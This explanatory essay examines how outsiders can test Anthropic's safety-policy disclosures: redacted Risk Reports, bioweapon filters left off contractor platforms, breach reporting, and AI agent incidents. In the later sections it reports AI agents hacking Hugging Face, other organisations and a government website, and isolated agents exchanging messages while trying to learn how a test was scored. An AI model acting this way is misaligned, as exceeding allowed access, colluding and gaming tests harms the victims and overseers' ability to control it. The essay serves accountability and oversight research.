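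A reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined a figure of 1.3, while the private version gave 1.97. Anthropic's finding was defensible with either figure if the standard is what was more likely than not. But a critic who thinks a developer should treat a threshold as crossed unless it can rule that out would have needed only the one sentence from the private version that gave the figure. To its credit, Anthropic let METR publish the figure, even though it had the right to remove non-public information from METR's review.

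Readers also need the wording of the threshold to compare one report with the next. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to cover models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The earlier version covered models that significantly help attackers, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). A model could be over the old threshold and under the new one, so a reader who compared the February and August findings without both definitions might think the danger had fallen.

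The policy lets Anthropic publish a report up to 30 days after the date of the facts it covers, and Anthropic used all 30 days in August. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Outsiders can't argue that this analysis is due if they don't know the model exists.

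### Safeguards that were not running

In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 its filters against help with biological weapons had not covered the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 contractors had access to these platforms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called the gap the most serious thing in the document. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, a setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged.

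Anthropic later used a model to screen all the exchanges. Of the 1,197 it flagged, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly worrying misuse. Even so, Anthropic raised its estimate of chemical and biological weapons risk from very low to low but not negligible. It also concluded that other undiscovered problems were now more likely.

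Anthropic published its February Risk Report while the gap was still open, and had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. No critic could have found the gap from that report, and Anthropic hadn't found it either. Outsiders need more than a list of safeguards to test a claim. If Anthropic had published how many exchanges the filters checked on each route into its models, a zero for the contractor platforms would have stood out months earlier.

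Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to many internal chat channels, confidential documents and source code, had it review the section on misaligned models, and published its criticisms. After a 24-minute review, the model described the section as honest and broadly faithful to what Anthropic believed, but found one passage more reassuring than the full record justified. It also criticised the omission of the most informative incident, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*, and Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

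Readers know that an important incident is missing, but not what happened. Publishing the review was a good decision, but a model's opinion on the safety of its developer's models can't replace the opinions of staff. Under Anthropic's policy, staff criticisms of a draft go to the executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the company doesn't have to publish them.

### The rules on redaction

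Version 3.4 of the policy lists four reasons for removing material from a public Risk Report: legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Anthropic does not treat the list as complete. Since 8 July 2026, it has had to disclose that each redaction exists. It also aims to give a brief reason for each one, but warns that these reasons will often be very general.

Anthropic says its February report already met the new standard, which shows how little the standard can require. The report's contents list has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]", between a description of protection levels and a section on the security of model weights, so readers can see where something is missing but learn almost nothing about what it is.

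Some of the four reasons for withholding information matter more than others when a threshold is disputed. Privacy seldom matters much, since a developer can remove a name without weakening its argument. Public safety is the strongest reason, because a precise account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help an attacker. Intellectual property is harder to judge, because much of the best evidence about research speed is commercially valuable, but a developer can also claim a number is a trade secret when it is only embarrassing.

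In its pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) removed commercially sensitive text only where it thought the public benefit of publishing did not justify the loss to the company. Under its current policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to make such a comparison but does not include one in its own reasons for redaction.

In July Anthropic stopped sharing the full report with all staff who had regular clearance, because some information important to the risk assessment was too sensitive to circulate throughout a growing company. At least 200 employees still receive the full report.

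The 200 readers are a useful check because they can compare the public version with the full one and object if it misleads. But the policy doesn't specify who chooses them or whether they must include people who work on safety. It bars Anthropic from using non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly, though an employee who spoke up would presumably still have to keep the redacted details secret.

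### How to tell whether a redaction matters

Anthropic calls a report "significantly redacted" if someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. Readers can partly apply this test themselves by assuming the missing text is as unfavourable as it could plausibly be and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

Suppose a developer treats a model as below a threshold if it fails at least three of five tests. The developer publishes four results and redacts the fifth. If the model failed three of the four, the missing result can't change the conclusion. If it failed only two, the conclusion depends on the fifth result, which outsiders can't see.

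The answer can also depend on the standard of proof, as it did with the missing estimate of just under 2 in August.

Most risk arguments are harder to divide than five test results, so readers often need help from someone who has seen the redacted text. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic showed all of that text to METR, to an internal team that looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments, and to other technical staff. It asked METR and the internal team whether the redactions were appropriate. In November 2026, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted its assessment and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that the public still had to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal.

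Before relying on a review, readers should check whether the developer could veto it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review for METR. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But when a developer has a veto, the public sees only the reviews it allowed, so a run of favourable reviews is weaker evidence than it seems. Giving reviewers the right to disclose that a veto had been used would mostly solve this.

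### Internal reports of a breach

Often only an employee can recognise a breach. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the tasks its policy specified for testing a model's autonomy, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. To detect the change, an outsider would have needed to know which tasks the testers used.

Under version 3.4, staff can report a suspected breach anonymously. They can report to an executive other than the Responsible Scaling Officer or, if the report is about the officer, to a board member. Anthropic must promptly investigate every report, take proportionate action if it confirms a breach, and document what it found. A separate policy, published in March 2026, lets employees ask informally about a possible breach.

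What happens next depends on the finding:

| Finding | What the board receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| No breach | Quarterly update | Nothing required |
| Breach without a material safety risk | Quarterly update | Nothing required |
| Breach with a material safety risk | Prompt notice | Notice, if Anthropic chooses |

The policy says that Anthropic "may" notify the public of the most serious breaches. A strong objection is that the company could confirm that it had broken the policy and created a material safety risk, yet keep this private without breaking the policy again. If Anthropic reports no serious breaches in a year, outsiders can't tell whether none occurred or it chose not to publish them, so they can't safely treat its silence as either good or bad news.

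An early notice could reveal a security flaw that staff haven't fixed or identify the employee who reported it. These risks are good reasons to delay publication or leave out details, but they don't justify leaving the company free to publish nothing.

Other rules partly fill the gap. Each Risk Report must discuss noteworthy cases in which Anthropic's safeguards departed from its earlier description of them, as when the biological filters failed. But this duty is about safeguards, so it might not cover a skipped approval or a late report. The annual outside review could catch those, though Anthropic has not promised to publish the result. An employee can also go to the California authorities under SB 53's whistleblower protections.

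A better rule would require Anthropic to publish how many reports it received and how many it confirmed each year, and to describe every confirmed breach within, say, 90 days. Anthropic could extend the deadline for an unfixed security flaw if the board agreed.

### The Hugging Face attack as a test of voluntary disclosure

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an internal test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI announced this the next day.

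OpenAI therefore told the public sooner than either state law would have required it to tell the authorities. California allows 15 days after discovery, and New York will allow 72 hours. But this case is weak evidence that voluntary disclosure works, because the victim had already gone public and might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several more informative disclosures by other developers. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations, which it did not name. No outside inquiry appears to have prompted this, although OpenAI's announcement nine days earlier had given every developer a reason to check. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, but Google did not disclose this until 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked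 about it.

Outsiders can struggle even to establish who was responsible. In September the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. The tactics matched earlier activity that Transluce had attributed to OpenAI's agents, but it would not confidently attribute these attempts to the company. OpenAI's logs could presumably have settled whether its agents were responsible.

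On 26 August OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on the Hugging Face attack. Press accounts had described two models escaping from a test environment. The reports showed that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. METR found that agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It also concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored rather than steal the answers. Hugging Face could not have learned most of this from its own systems. These details matter because the safeguards a commitment requires can depend on whether a model acted against its developer's intentions.

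The reports also gave outsiders a standard for judging other companies. In a follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress asked Anthropic for a similarly detailed report on its three incidents, with a complete timeline and METR's full findings. They called Anthropic's unwillingness to provide information they had already requested "deeply concerning".

California did not compel any of OpenAI's disclosures. The attack reportedly fell outside SB 53's rules, most of which apply only to physical harm or catastrophic damage. Even if the reporting duty had applied, OpenAI would have had to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not directly to the public. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law that would make AI companies disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI asked California for stronger rules 18 days later,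 but did not say whether it would monitor models during training if the state refused.

### Disclosure without a decider

Disclosure can be enough for outsiders to test a claim when the commitment requires little judgment. After Anthropic published the dates of its late tests in 2024, anyone could see that it had missed the three-month limit.

Even if Anthropic had published every figure in August, a critic could have accepted them all and still disagreed about whether the research threshold was met. The company would have argued that it probably had not been met, while the critic would have argued that the company could not rule it out. More evidence about research speed would not have settled which of these standards the policy required.

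Publicity can still put pressure on a developer. METR published its doubts about the August finding on 5 November, and Anthropic determined five days later that the threshold was met. METR may have influenced the timing, but the sequence is weak evidence of that because Anthropic had told investors three days before METR's review that it might soon meet the threshold. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish promised on the day of the review that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against its policy. Outsiders could use that analysis to check the November determination if it included the forecasts behind the determination.

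Pressure doesn't oblige a company to do anything, however. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that by late November more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed a statement criticising Anthropic's risk-taking. The organisers released the statement the day before Anthropic went public, and the company still raised a record $81 billion.

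Besides writing down their forecasts, developers could publish a rule before each round of tests for how they would treat an unclear result. Outsiders could then compare the results with that rule without anyone's permission. They would still have to trust that the results were complete and would need someone else to make the developer act on them.
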